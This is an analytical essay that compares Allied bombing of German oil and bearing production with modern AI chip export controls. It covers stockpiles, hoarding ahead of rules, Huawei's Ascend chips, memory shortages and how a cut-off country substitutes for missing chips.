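By the spring of 1944 the bombers could attack the same target repeatedly. Long-range fighters, especially the P-51 Mustang, now escorted them into Germany, and commanders had ordered the escorts to hunt German fighters instead of only guarding the bombers. German opposition in the air soon stopped being effective.

Germany had almost no natural oil, so before the war it built plants to make fuel from coal. The planners of 1943 estimated that these synthetic plants supplied only 13 per cent of Axis refined oil. The Survey later described them as Germany's chief source of oil and its only source of aviation fuel, and found that Romania and Hungary together had supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuels in 1943. The planners seem to have underrated the plants, although their figure covers the whole Axis and the Survey's covers Germany alone.

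The first attacks on the synthetic plants came on 12 and 28 May 1944, and by July the Allies had hit every major one. The plants' combined output fell from an average of 310,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel output fell even more steeply, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany appointed another commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, who used as many as 350,000 men to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. Repairs were often remarkably quick, as they were at Leuna, the largest plant.

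| Attack on Leuna | Production resumed | Highest output before the next heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | After about 10 days | Partial operation |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity, early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53%, on 19 July |
| 20 July | 23 July | 35%, on 27 July |
| Seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28%, on 20 November |

Leuna's recovery in June and July depended on how long the bombers stayed away. The plant returned to three-quarters of capacity after forty days without an attack, about half after thirteen days and about a third after eight. With a four-month pause, like the one at Schweinfurt, it might well have recovered completely. Its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war, but keeping it that low took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, compared with about 12,000 tons for the whole campaign against bearings.

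German oil consumption exceeded production from May onwards, and after about six months stocks were practically exhausted. In August the Soviet army occupied the Romanian oilfields, which left Germany dependent on the plants under attack. The air force cut pilot training and reduced the trial running of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. Fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September, when the synthetic plants made only 5,000 tons of aviation fuel. The Survey could not establish what happened to most of these fighters, but suggested that a lack of fuel or pilots had kept some of them on the ground. The German army attacked in the Ardennes in December without enough fuel for the operation, and counted on capturing Allied stocks. Early in 1945, Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula that could not move for lack of fuel.

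### Railways or oil

The attack on oil could have begun about two months earlier if Eisenhower had not chosen railways in March. Solly Zuckerman, a scientist attached to the air forces that were to support the invasion, had proposed a very large attack on the marshalling yards of France and Belgium, where railways sort wagons into trains. Eisenhower's deputy, Air Chief Marshal Tedder, backed him. They modelled the plan on the 1943 bombing of yards in Sicily and mainland Italy.

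Rostow's unit examined the Italian evidence and disagreed. He reports that by early 1944 the air forces in Italy had largely given up on rail yards and were cutting bridges and open track. The unit wanted to do the same in France, and to bomb fuel and ammunition dumps. It expected this to block German supplies more thoroughly with fewer bombers, which would leave some free for oil. But the American bomber command was reluctant to interfere in tactical policy and submitted only the oil plan. Eisenhower therefore had to choose between yards and oil, which Rostow calls "false alternatives", without hearing of the bridge plan.

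The Allies later tried the bridge plan. In May a handful of fighter-bombers destroyed a bridge over the Seine at Vernon, and by the day of the landings every Seine bridge between Paris and the sea was out of use. The Americans also began bombing oil targets before oil became a priority. In April their raids on the railway yards at Ploesti also hit the refineries next door, and Eisenhower gave special permission for the two May attacks on synthetic oil plants.

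Each side later claimed that events had proved it right. Rostow wrote that the American bombers "undoubtedly" made their greatest contribution by attacking oil. He also conceded that the evidence available in March could not have settled Eisenhower's doubt about timing. A post-war British survey supported the case for attacking transport. Zuckerman reprinted an excerpt in his memoirs without mentioning that he had written the survey's conclusions himself, as Parks points out in *Asymmetries and the Identification of Legitimate Military Objectives*.

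The British survey's author had a stake in its conclusions, but the survey also had evidence. Broadberry and Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare in Modern History*, call it the only data-driven attempt they know of to measure what economic warfare did to fighting power. Its staff compared heavily bombed towns and railway lines with others that had escaped, and found that the final collapse of war production followed the fall in rail shipments by one to two months. This timing fits the claim that the loss of transport stopped the factories, although many other things were damaging the German economy at the same time. Mierzejewski (2017), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, also stresses railways. German industry depended on coal that arrived by rail and inland waterway, and the Allies cut this link only in late 1944, after Tedder had built a new consensus among the commanders.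 This supports bombing the railways inside Germany, but it is much weaker evidence for bombing the French and Belgian yards before the landings, as Zuckerman wanted.

Parks concludes that bombing oil and bombing transport both contributed to Germany's defeat. The oil attacks mostly kept aircraft and tanks from moving by depriving them of fuel, while the transport attacks mostly shut down factories by cutting off their coal. The better target therefore depended on what the Allies needed to stop and how soon.

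### Three centuries of economic warfare

Much of the literature relies on Germany, which is an unusual case to generalise from. Broadberry and Harrison (2025) draw on eight case studies, from the wars between England and France after 1688 to the sanctions on South Africa under apartheid. None includes an immediate success, and economic attack alone never won a protracted war.

In most of these cases the attacker expected its opponent either to give in or to suffer the intended damage. But the target could also run down stocks, find substitutes, smuggle, look for new allies or seize new sources of supply. It could even start a wider war, as Japan did in 1941 when American sanctions threatened its oil. All these responses use up resources, and Broadberry and Harrison argue that economic warfare works as this burden accumulates. Governments shift the burden to civilians for as long as civilians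 have anything left to give up, so the effect on fighting power is small at first and may later grow suddenly.

Germany's supply of nitrogen followed this pattern. Farmers needed it for fertiliser and arms factories for explosives, and most of it came from the synthetic oil plants. During 1944 monthly output fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000. At first the government maintained the arms factories' supply at the expense of agriculture, which had received 54 per cent of all nitrogen in the previous crop year. It planned to cut that share to 25 per cent and later abolished it. By the end of the year there was little left to take from farmers, production of explosives fell, and factories began mixing rock salt into shell fillings.

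Preparing for a blockade can also make a country more vulnerable to one. Before the war, Germany, Italy and Japan stopped importing goods that they could do without or easily make at home. They traded less as a result, but a larger share of what they still imported was oil, ore and other goods that they could hardly replace at any price.

The closest precedent for modern export controls is the Western embargo on selling arms and advanced technology to communist countries during the Cold War. The case study found that the embargo had observable but relatively small economic effects, and that Soviet industrial espionage made up for only a little of what the embargo blocked. The planned economies lost far more through their own inefficiency than through the embargo.

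Broadberry and Harrison conclude that economic pressure works best alongside "complementary force", meaning actual fighting or a credible threat of it. Fighting uses up supplies while economic attack makes them harder to replace, and a credible threat discourages the target from seizing what it lacks. This casts doubt, at least as a general rule, on the German witness's claim that bombing alone could have won the war. But they acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of economic pressure, because so much else changed during each conflict. Their paper is also not an independent check on Olson, since Harrison wrote the 2022 essay on him and both works rely on the same examples.

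### Why oil succeeded where bearings failed

Oil differed from bearings in several ways. Germany was short of oil throughout the war and already relied on a substitute, so it had few easy savings left, whereas bearings were plentiful enough that manufacturers used them where they didn't need to. The oil plants were also vast and complex, and Geilenberg's programme to disperse them and move them underground was unfinished when the war ended. Bearing production was easier to move because most of the machine tools survived the raids. By 1944 the bombers could also keep returning, which they couldn't in the autumn of 1943, and the Soviet army had cut off Romanian oil.

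A fuel shortage also reached the front faster than a bearing shortage. A tank needs most of its bearings once, when the factory builds it, but it needs fuel whenever it moves. Cutting off bearings threatens only new weapons and repairs, while a fuel shortage affects every vehicle and aircraft already in service.

There are only two cases, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most. Synthetic rubber offers a partial test. Its plants depended on the oil plants for gas and hydrogen, so the same campaign cut rubber production to about a sixth of its wartime peak by the end of 1944. Germany had begun the war with at most two or three months' supply in stock. Yet the Survey found no sign that the rubber shortage limited war production or army movements before Germany surrendered, although it thought the shortage would have become critical if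 the war had gone on. Tyres last for months, so those already on German trucks presumably kept them running.

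## How stockpiles and installed chips delay a control

A ban on chip sales leaves a country in a similar position to Germany with its tyres. New chips stop arriving, but the installed base (the chips already running in the country's data centres) keeps working, so the ban removes no computing power on the day it begins. Its effect a year or two later depends on how long the chips last, how many the country stockpiled beforehand and how fast everyone else's stock grows.

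### Old chips in a growing world

A stock of AI chips turns over slowly, as did the German submarine fleet of 1943, which had a turnover time of 50 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that the chips OpenAI rents on long contracts stay in OpenAI's fleet for multiple years. If a chip lasts five years, to take a round figure, a stock of constant size has a turnover time of 60 months.

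Losses start even more slowly for a country cut off after a period of rapid growth, because most of its chips are new. Suppose its stock had tripled every year. When the ban begins, two-thirds of the chips are less than a year old and only about 3 per cent are more than three years old. If each chip lasts five years, the country loses about 3 per cent of its chips within two years, 11 per cent within three, 33 per cent within four, and the rest in the fifth. In practice, some chips fail early and others last longer, so the decline would be less abrupt.

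The comparison with submarines breaks down in one respect. The Allies had to reduce the number of submarines, because each one could still sink ships. A government that restricts chips usually cares about its lead, which grows whenever its own side installs more of them. If the target's stock stands still while everyone else's multiplies by a factor g each year, then:

relative stock after t years = g^(−t)

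The relative stock is the ratio of the target's stock to everyone else's, as a share of what that ratio was when the ban began. If g is 3, the relative stock falls to 33 per cent after one year and 11 per cent after two. A hoard that keeps the target on pace for the first h years delays the decline by h years, so the relative stock after t years is g^(−(t − h)) instead of g^(−t). With a six-month hoard, it is 3^(−1.5), or 19 per cent, after two years.

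A growth factor of 3 matches 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Growth may have slowed since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of running estimates, reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

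| Growth factor a year (g) | Basis in Epoch's estimates | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2 years, with a six-month hoard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Quarterly sales since 2024 | 40% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | World stock in 2025 | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| 3.3 | Total capacity since 2022 | 30% | 9% | 17% |

Measuring only raw computing power may understate the decline. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, because this work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. At that rate, the ratio of a frozen stock to world capacity would fall to about 5 per cent of its starting value in two years.

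Keeping pace by hoarding quickly becomes expensive. To last h years, the target's hoard must be g^h − 1 times its existing stock, where g is the annual growth factor. If g is 3, the hoard must be 73 per cent of the existing stock to last six months, twice the stock to last one year and eight times the stock to last two.

Because chips take time to install, a control's effect is delayed even if no one stockpiles deliberately. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. If a country with the same proportion of uninstalled chips lost access to new ones, its working stock would still grow by between a quarter and two-thirds as it installed the chips it had already bought.

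### Finished chips

China's purchases in 2022 and 2023 give a rough test of the formula. After the rules of October 2022, Nvidia sold China two adapted chips, the A800 and H800, until the United States restricted those too in October 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 237,000 of these chips, equivalent in computing power to about 155,000 H100s. That was about 10 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's count up to the end of 2023. Two years later, the same chips made up less than 1 per cent of the world's stock, although most were presumably still working. These figures slightly overstate the fall, because Epoch's count for 2023 omits several manufacturers included later.

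The size of this purchase is disputed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at 790,000 chips, more than three times Epoch's total. Epoch's sales estimates don't show much of a rush before the ban. H800 sales rose 76 per cent in the last full quarter before the October 2023 rule, but sales of the ordinary H100 and H200, which went to customers elsewhere, rose 72 per cent. Chinese buyers may have wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. Epoch's figures are also modelled rather than observed, so a brief rush might not appear in them.

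After 2023, China bought weaker Nvidia chips, made some of its own and smuggled others, but its share of the world's AI computing power still fell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the central estimate would raise China's share to about 8 per cent.

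CSIS raised a serious objection to using national totals as the measure. It argued that even if China fell far behind in total, it would need only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories. CSIS judged that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training cluster at the time.

But existing chips can delay a control's effect for only a limited time. Suppose a country's whole stock is ten times what the largest training run needs. Epoch estimates that the computing power used for such runs grows four to five times a year, though it has little data since early 2025. At fourfold growth, a single run would need the entire stock after about 20 months. CSIS doesn't do this calculation, but it also expects China's mix of chips to fall short once one model needs millions of them.

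A government could also take chips from less important work, as Germany took nitrogen from farmers. Epoch thinks the five best-supplied AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is used to run smaller models or recommend posts and advertisements. If a cut-off country's leading laboratories held 40 per cent of its chips and the government gave them all the others, their supply would grow to 2.5 times its original size, enough to match a year of growth elsewhere at the recent rate. That is an upper limit, since the chips would be of many types and spread over many sites.

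### Memory and dies

A country can also stockpile components. China's stockpiles supplied Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest account of these stockpiles and estimates the size of each.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls. Patel and colleagues say it has used shell companies to place orders there. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two of these dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues think Huawei would otherwise have produced far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025, when its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, was still struggling to increase output. The stockpile gave Huawei roughly two years to prepare a replacement.

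China bought its high-bandwidth memory more openly. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between those dates. They describe Samsung as exporting all it could throughout the quarter, so the 7 million may include some shipments from October and November. Stacks from other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

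A chip needs both memory and logic, so the smaller stockpile limits how many chips can be made. The two were well matched at first, but memory became the bottleneck once SMIC could make enough logic dies. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that some would last into 2026 and that, together with memory smuggled in 2025, it could supply about 430,000 more 910Cs that year. The December purchases therefore seem to have delayed the full effect of the HBM control by one to two years.

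Components also go out of date. Most of the Samsung memory was HBM2E, an older type that does not suit Huawei's newer 950DT chip. Epoch therefore expects Huawei to use what is left in more 910Cs, a design from the previous year.

The memory stockpile was large for Huawei but small by world standards. By Epoch's conversion, the 1.6 million 910Cs it could supply would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so those 910Cs would match less than three weeks of Nvidia's output.

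### Machines that keep producing

Chipmaking equipment is the most valuable thing to stockpile because it keeps producing chips. Suppose a stockpile of machines can process 10,000 silicon wafers a month and each wafer yields 30 usable Ascend dies (both figures are invented). The machines would make 300,000 dies a month. Their total output would match Huawei's whole stock of TSMC dies in under ten months, and they would keep producing for years.

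The evidence that Chinese firms hoarded equipment is strong, although the total is uncertain. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022. By 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion and had become the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist. The United States had still not done so when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025.

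Much of the equipment came from American allies. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch firms from its own equipment rules on the understanding that their governments will adopt similar ones. Those governments often do so six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories place rush orders, and Japanese toolmakers charge extra for fast delivery. Patel and colleagues report that many important suppliers earn well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China. Part of that revenue is ordinary trade, because China also builds many factories for older chips that the controls don't cover.

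Stockpiled chipmaking equipment needs spare parts and a trained workforce, and a new factory takes time to produce chips with few defects. SMIC had the equipment for 7-nanometre chips, but its yields of large AI dies were still poor in 2025. In the wartime planners' terms, equipment has greater depth than chips, so stockpiling it helps little in the first year but a great deal later.

A country with constant chip output also falls behind if output elsewhere keeps growing. Suppose its hoarded machines make enough chips each year to equal its entire starting stock, while everyone else's stock triples each year. After two years the country has three times as many chips as it started with, but its relative stock has fallen to 33 per cent of its starting level (3 ÷ 9). After four years it is 6 per cent (5 ÷ 81). That is still five times what it would be without the machines, but the country would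 need to keep adding machines to maintain its relative stock, which a continuing ban on equipment is meant to prevent.

### Reserving computing power abroad

In November 2026 Chinese companies tried to stockpile access to rented chips. They had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia, and ChinaTalk estimated that these chips supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a Singapore cloud company then made tighter rules likely. On 12 November Reuters reported, in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (Khaleej Times, 2026), that some companies had contacted data-centre operators to reserve capacity and that a large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Traders in China's grey market had also begun to stockpile restricted chips. The report relied on unnamed sources,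 who gave no quantities.

The buyers had very little time, because BIS released a rule on remote access four days later and it took effect on 19 November. A reservation also protects a buyer much less than a chip in a Chinese warehouse does, because the reserved chips stay where another government can regulate the operator. The new rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

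A rental control works much faster than a sales ban. If China lost all of its rented capacity, it would keep 60 per cent of its computing power. If world computing power grows 2.5 times a year, a sales ban that froze China's stock would take nearly seven months to cut China's share of the world total by the same proportion. The actual loss from the rental control will probably be smaller, since the rule allows some rental without a licence and does not apply to data centres inside the United States.

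There were early signs of an effect. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported in late November that Asian operators were offering American buyers capacity meant for Chinese clients. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. But the price was already falling in October, before the rule, and the figures come from a start-up building an exchange for computing power.

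### Warning time and allied agreement

Buyers can hoard only if they expect a control and can still buy. Patel and colleagues attribute 7 million of China's HBM stacks to the few weeks before the HBM rule was enforced. If their figures are right, those weeks roughly doubled China's stockpile, from 6 million stacks to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs instead of 750,000.

Buyers usually learn of a rule well before the government announces it. Patel and colleagues say that the US government and the press had signalled the HBM controls for many months. Buyers could also have anticipated the remote-access rule. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the subject in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and according to The Tech Portal, the news site The Information described the rule before BIS issued it.

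BIS can shorten the official warning by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule of this kind, on which BIS accepted comments for 60 days after publication. The rule gave goods already in transit a conditional 30-day exemption. Such an exemption leaves little room for hoarding, because buyers cannot use it for new orders. A later compliance date for everyone, as with HBM, encourages buyers to order as much as sellers can ship before that date.

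Issuing a rule quickly, without consultation, means companies can't point out mistakes before they do harm. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, thought that the way the new rule adds up capacity across linked data centres needed comment. BIS also claimed that its rules had prohibited much of this rental since October 2023, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly prohibit it. Such a claim makes hoarding less attractive, since a company can't be sure of keeping the capacity it reserved early, but it also makes honest companies less certain of what the law allows.

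Surprise is hardest to achieve when allies must first agree to a control. Suppose American and allied firms each make half of the world's supply of a tool, and the allies need six months to agree. If Washington waits for them, China can buy from everyone for six months, and the talks will probably leak. If Washington acts at once, China can buy only from the allied firms during that time. China's stockpile then cannot be larger than if Washington had waited, provided the allies join on the same date either way.

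That condition may not hold. During the gap, allied firms win customers from American rivals, which gives them a reason to lobby for delay. If those firms have spare capacity, the American ban may deny China very little in the meantime. Waiting is therefore better when acting alone would put the agreement at risk, and acting first is better when the allies are likely to follow anyway or can't supply much more than they do now.

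This dilemma mostly does not arise with EUV machines, because ASML is the only seller and no other company can fill rush orders while Washington negotiates with the Dutch government. The Netherlands could still let ASML deliver machines during the negotiations, but each one takes so long to build that even a determined buyer could not stockpile many.

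## How a cut-off country substitutes for missing chips

Stockpiles run out, so a country that faces a long ban has to find other ways to get computing power, much as German manufacturers replaced ball bearings with plain bearings. How much this costs depends on how good the substitutes are and how many suppliers the ban fails to cover.

### A formula for the cost of a cut-off

Economists measure ease of substitution with a number called the elasticity of substitution, here written s. If s is 3 and foreign chips become 1 per cent dearer relative to domestic ones, buyers shift the ratio between the two by about 3 per cent towards domestic chips. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, use a model with a constant s to work out what a country loses when a powerful rival stops selling to it. Applied to computing power, the model gives the cost of one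 unit as:

unit cost = (sum of b × p^(1 − s))^(1/(1 − s))

Here p is the price of each input and b reflects how useful it is. Each input's share of total spending equals its share of the sum. If a control removes inputs that made up a share w of spending, only 1 − w of the sum remains, and the unit cost is multiplied by:

(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

| Share of spending removed (w) | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
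|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 times | 5 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 400 times | 20 times | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |

None of these values of s is a measurement, but the table shows that most of the cost increase comes from covering the last few suppliers. If s is 3, a control on 99 per cent of the supply raises costs tenfold. If suppliers with another 4 per cent of the market can keep selling, costs rise only 4.5-fold.

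The results also depend heavily on s. As s falls towards 1, the cost rises without limit, and at 1 or below, losing any input stops production altogether. In the extreme case, s is zero and inputs must be used in fixed proportions, an assumption Olson criticised in wartime planning. Within a single chip, s is close to zero, because a processor designed around HBM can't run without it. It is higher for a data-centre operator, who can choose among several makes of chip. It also tends to rise over time, as engineers redesign chips and rewrite software.

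The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell any quantity at their old prices, which is a poor fit for chips. If a buyer's budget stays the same and 99 per cent of its supply disappears, it must buy 100 times as much from the remaining suppliers. Chip factories can't expand that much in a year or two, so in the short run the loss may be much larger than the formula predicts.

A later ban also does less additional harm once domestic suppliers have grown. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026. If that were also its share of spending and s were 3, losing Nvidia entirely would raise costs by 23 per cent. This probably understates the harm, because Nvidia's chips tend to cost more, and China had already borne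 much of the cost of earlier controls. The share is also disputed. Nvidia's chief executive says it has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

### Chips made without EUV machines

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines. It uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can't print the finest patterns in one pass, so it splits each pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer repeatedly. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which CSIS says was well beyond what experts had thought possible. But the extra passes slow production, raise its cost and make errors more likely.

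SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 per cent and TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030.

Costs are harder to establish. An Asia Society article cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that its yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. The article does not say whether the cost estimate includes the effect of the low yield. If it is the cost per wafer, each working chip costs about 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's.

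SMIC has more room to increase output than to improve quality. Patel and colleagues forecast that its capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre generation and finer would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 of these. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese chipmakers as a group plan to increase advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

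Even an increase on that scale, which would multiply wafer output by about 17 in five years, might not be enough for China to catch up. If world sales of AI computing power kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, they would grow almost 100-fold over the same period. China would then need nearly six times as much computing power from each wafer just to maintain its present share.

Chinese EUV machines would remove the limit on quality. CSIS reported that Huawei was allegedly testing a prototype and aimed for volume production by 2027. Epoch thinks Chinese machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. The analysts in UDN's report expect China to need at least ten years to match today's technology, and the most pessimistic say fifty.

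### Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend. Epoch expects a smaller gap per dollar, with the B300 providing about 3.4 times as much computing power, but this assumes the Ascend costs $20,000, and Huawei has not published a price.

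Huawei's Ascend 950 shows how poor yields limit performance. Each of the two logic dies in the Ascend 910C measured about 665 square millimetres. For the 950, Huawei relied less on TSMC's dies and more on SMIC's, and reduced each die to about 400 square millimetres. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a large die is much more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If D were 0.3 (an invented figure), 14 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 per cent of the smaller ones. The smaller die wastes less silicon but has less room for computing circuits.

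Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million processors in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. The estimate depends on where Huawei can find memory.

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
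| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

About a third of these processors depend on foreign memory. Together, the 1.5 million processors have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The top of Epoch's range is only 6 per cent.

Other estimates are similar or lower. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately made generous assumptions about Huawei's production, with 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States in 2026. CFR and the Hudson witness argue for keeping the controls, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but Epoch reaches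 much the same result using a different method.

Chinese buyers want more of these chips than Huawei can make. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and strong demand has reportedly raised the price of the 950PR by about 20 per cent. UDN reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones and that the one real problem was capacity. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 and to ease considerably within five years.

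### Larger clusters of weaker chips

An operator can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. The analyst Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what matters is the quality of the chips times their quantity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks so closely that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system links 72. If Huawei filled such a system with Ascend 950s, it would perform 768,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers (384 × 2,000 trillion), while 72 B300s would perform 972,000 trillion. Huawei's system would perform about a fifth fewer operations per second than Nvidia's while using more than five times as many chips.

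Epoch thinks Huawei competes best in these systems. Large clusters still waste some capacity because chips sit idle until data arrives from other chips. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their advertised speed than Nvidia's do. The extra electricity use may matter less in China, where power is cheap and data centres are quick to build.

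A cluster also doesn't add to the supply of chips. Every Ascend chip in one data centre is unavailable to another, and the total remains small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Developers could try to train one model across several data centres, as CSIS says Chinese developers reportedly do already. They would then not need a single enormous site, but they would still need the chips.

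### Domestic memory

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do. China's best hope of making its own is CXMT, which already had 10 per cent of the world market for ordinary memory in the second quarter of 2026. In October, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. The report, carried in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, relied on two unnamed people. They put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix of South Korea, the market leader. At the same cost per wafer, each usable CXMT stack would cost between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much as one from SK Hynix.

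CXMT's product also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, while Samsung had already begun selling HBM4, the next generation. CXMT's willingness to go ahead with such poor yields suggests how severe the shortage is. Smuggled memory can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

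Huawei has partly avoided its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using slower memory for work that needs less bandwidth. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory again. Huawei's 950PR chip is for the first stage and probably uses something like the low-power memory found in phones, which gives it only half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei puts the scarce HBM in the 950DT, which is for the second stage.

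Epoch expects Chinese production of HBM to grow fast. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and by 2028 it may have only 11 times as much. But Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, and Epoch expects that advantage to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gaps for 2028 gives 99, so with Chinese memory alone Huawei would produce only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers, it would reach about 11 per cent.

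By then, the main bottleneck would be the performance of each chip. Huawei plans to quadruple it between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Since SMIC's processes will hardly improve, most of the gain has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. One faulty joint can ruin a package of working dies, so the plan depends on how well Chinese packaging firms perform.

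In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, but the first Ascend with this design is due only in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much finer process. Huawei is also designing its own HBM and will present it in February 2027. According to UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface*, the memory's interface would be twice as wide as the HBM4 standard, though nobody outside Huawei knows whether it can make the memory economically.

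### More efficient algorithms

A country short of chips can also try to do more with each one. DeepSeek is the best-known example. According to its December 2024 technical report, training the V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. These figures cover the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek still relied on American chips to train V3.

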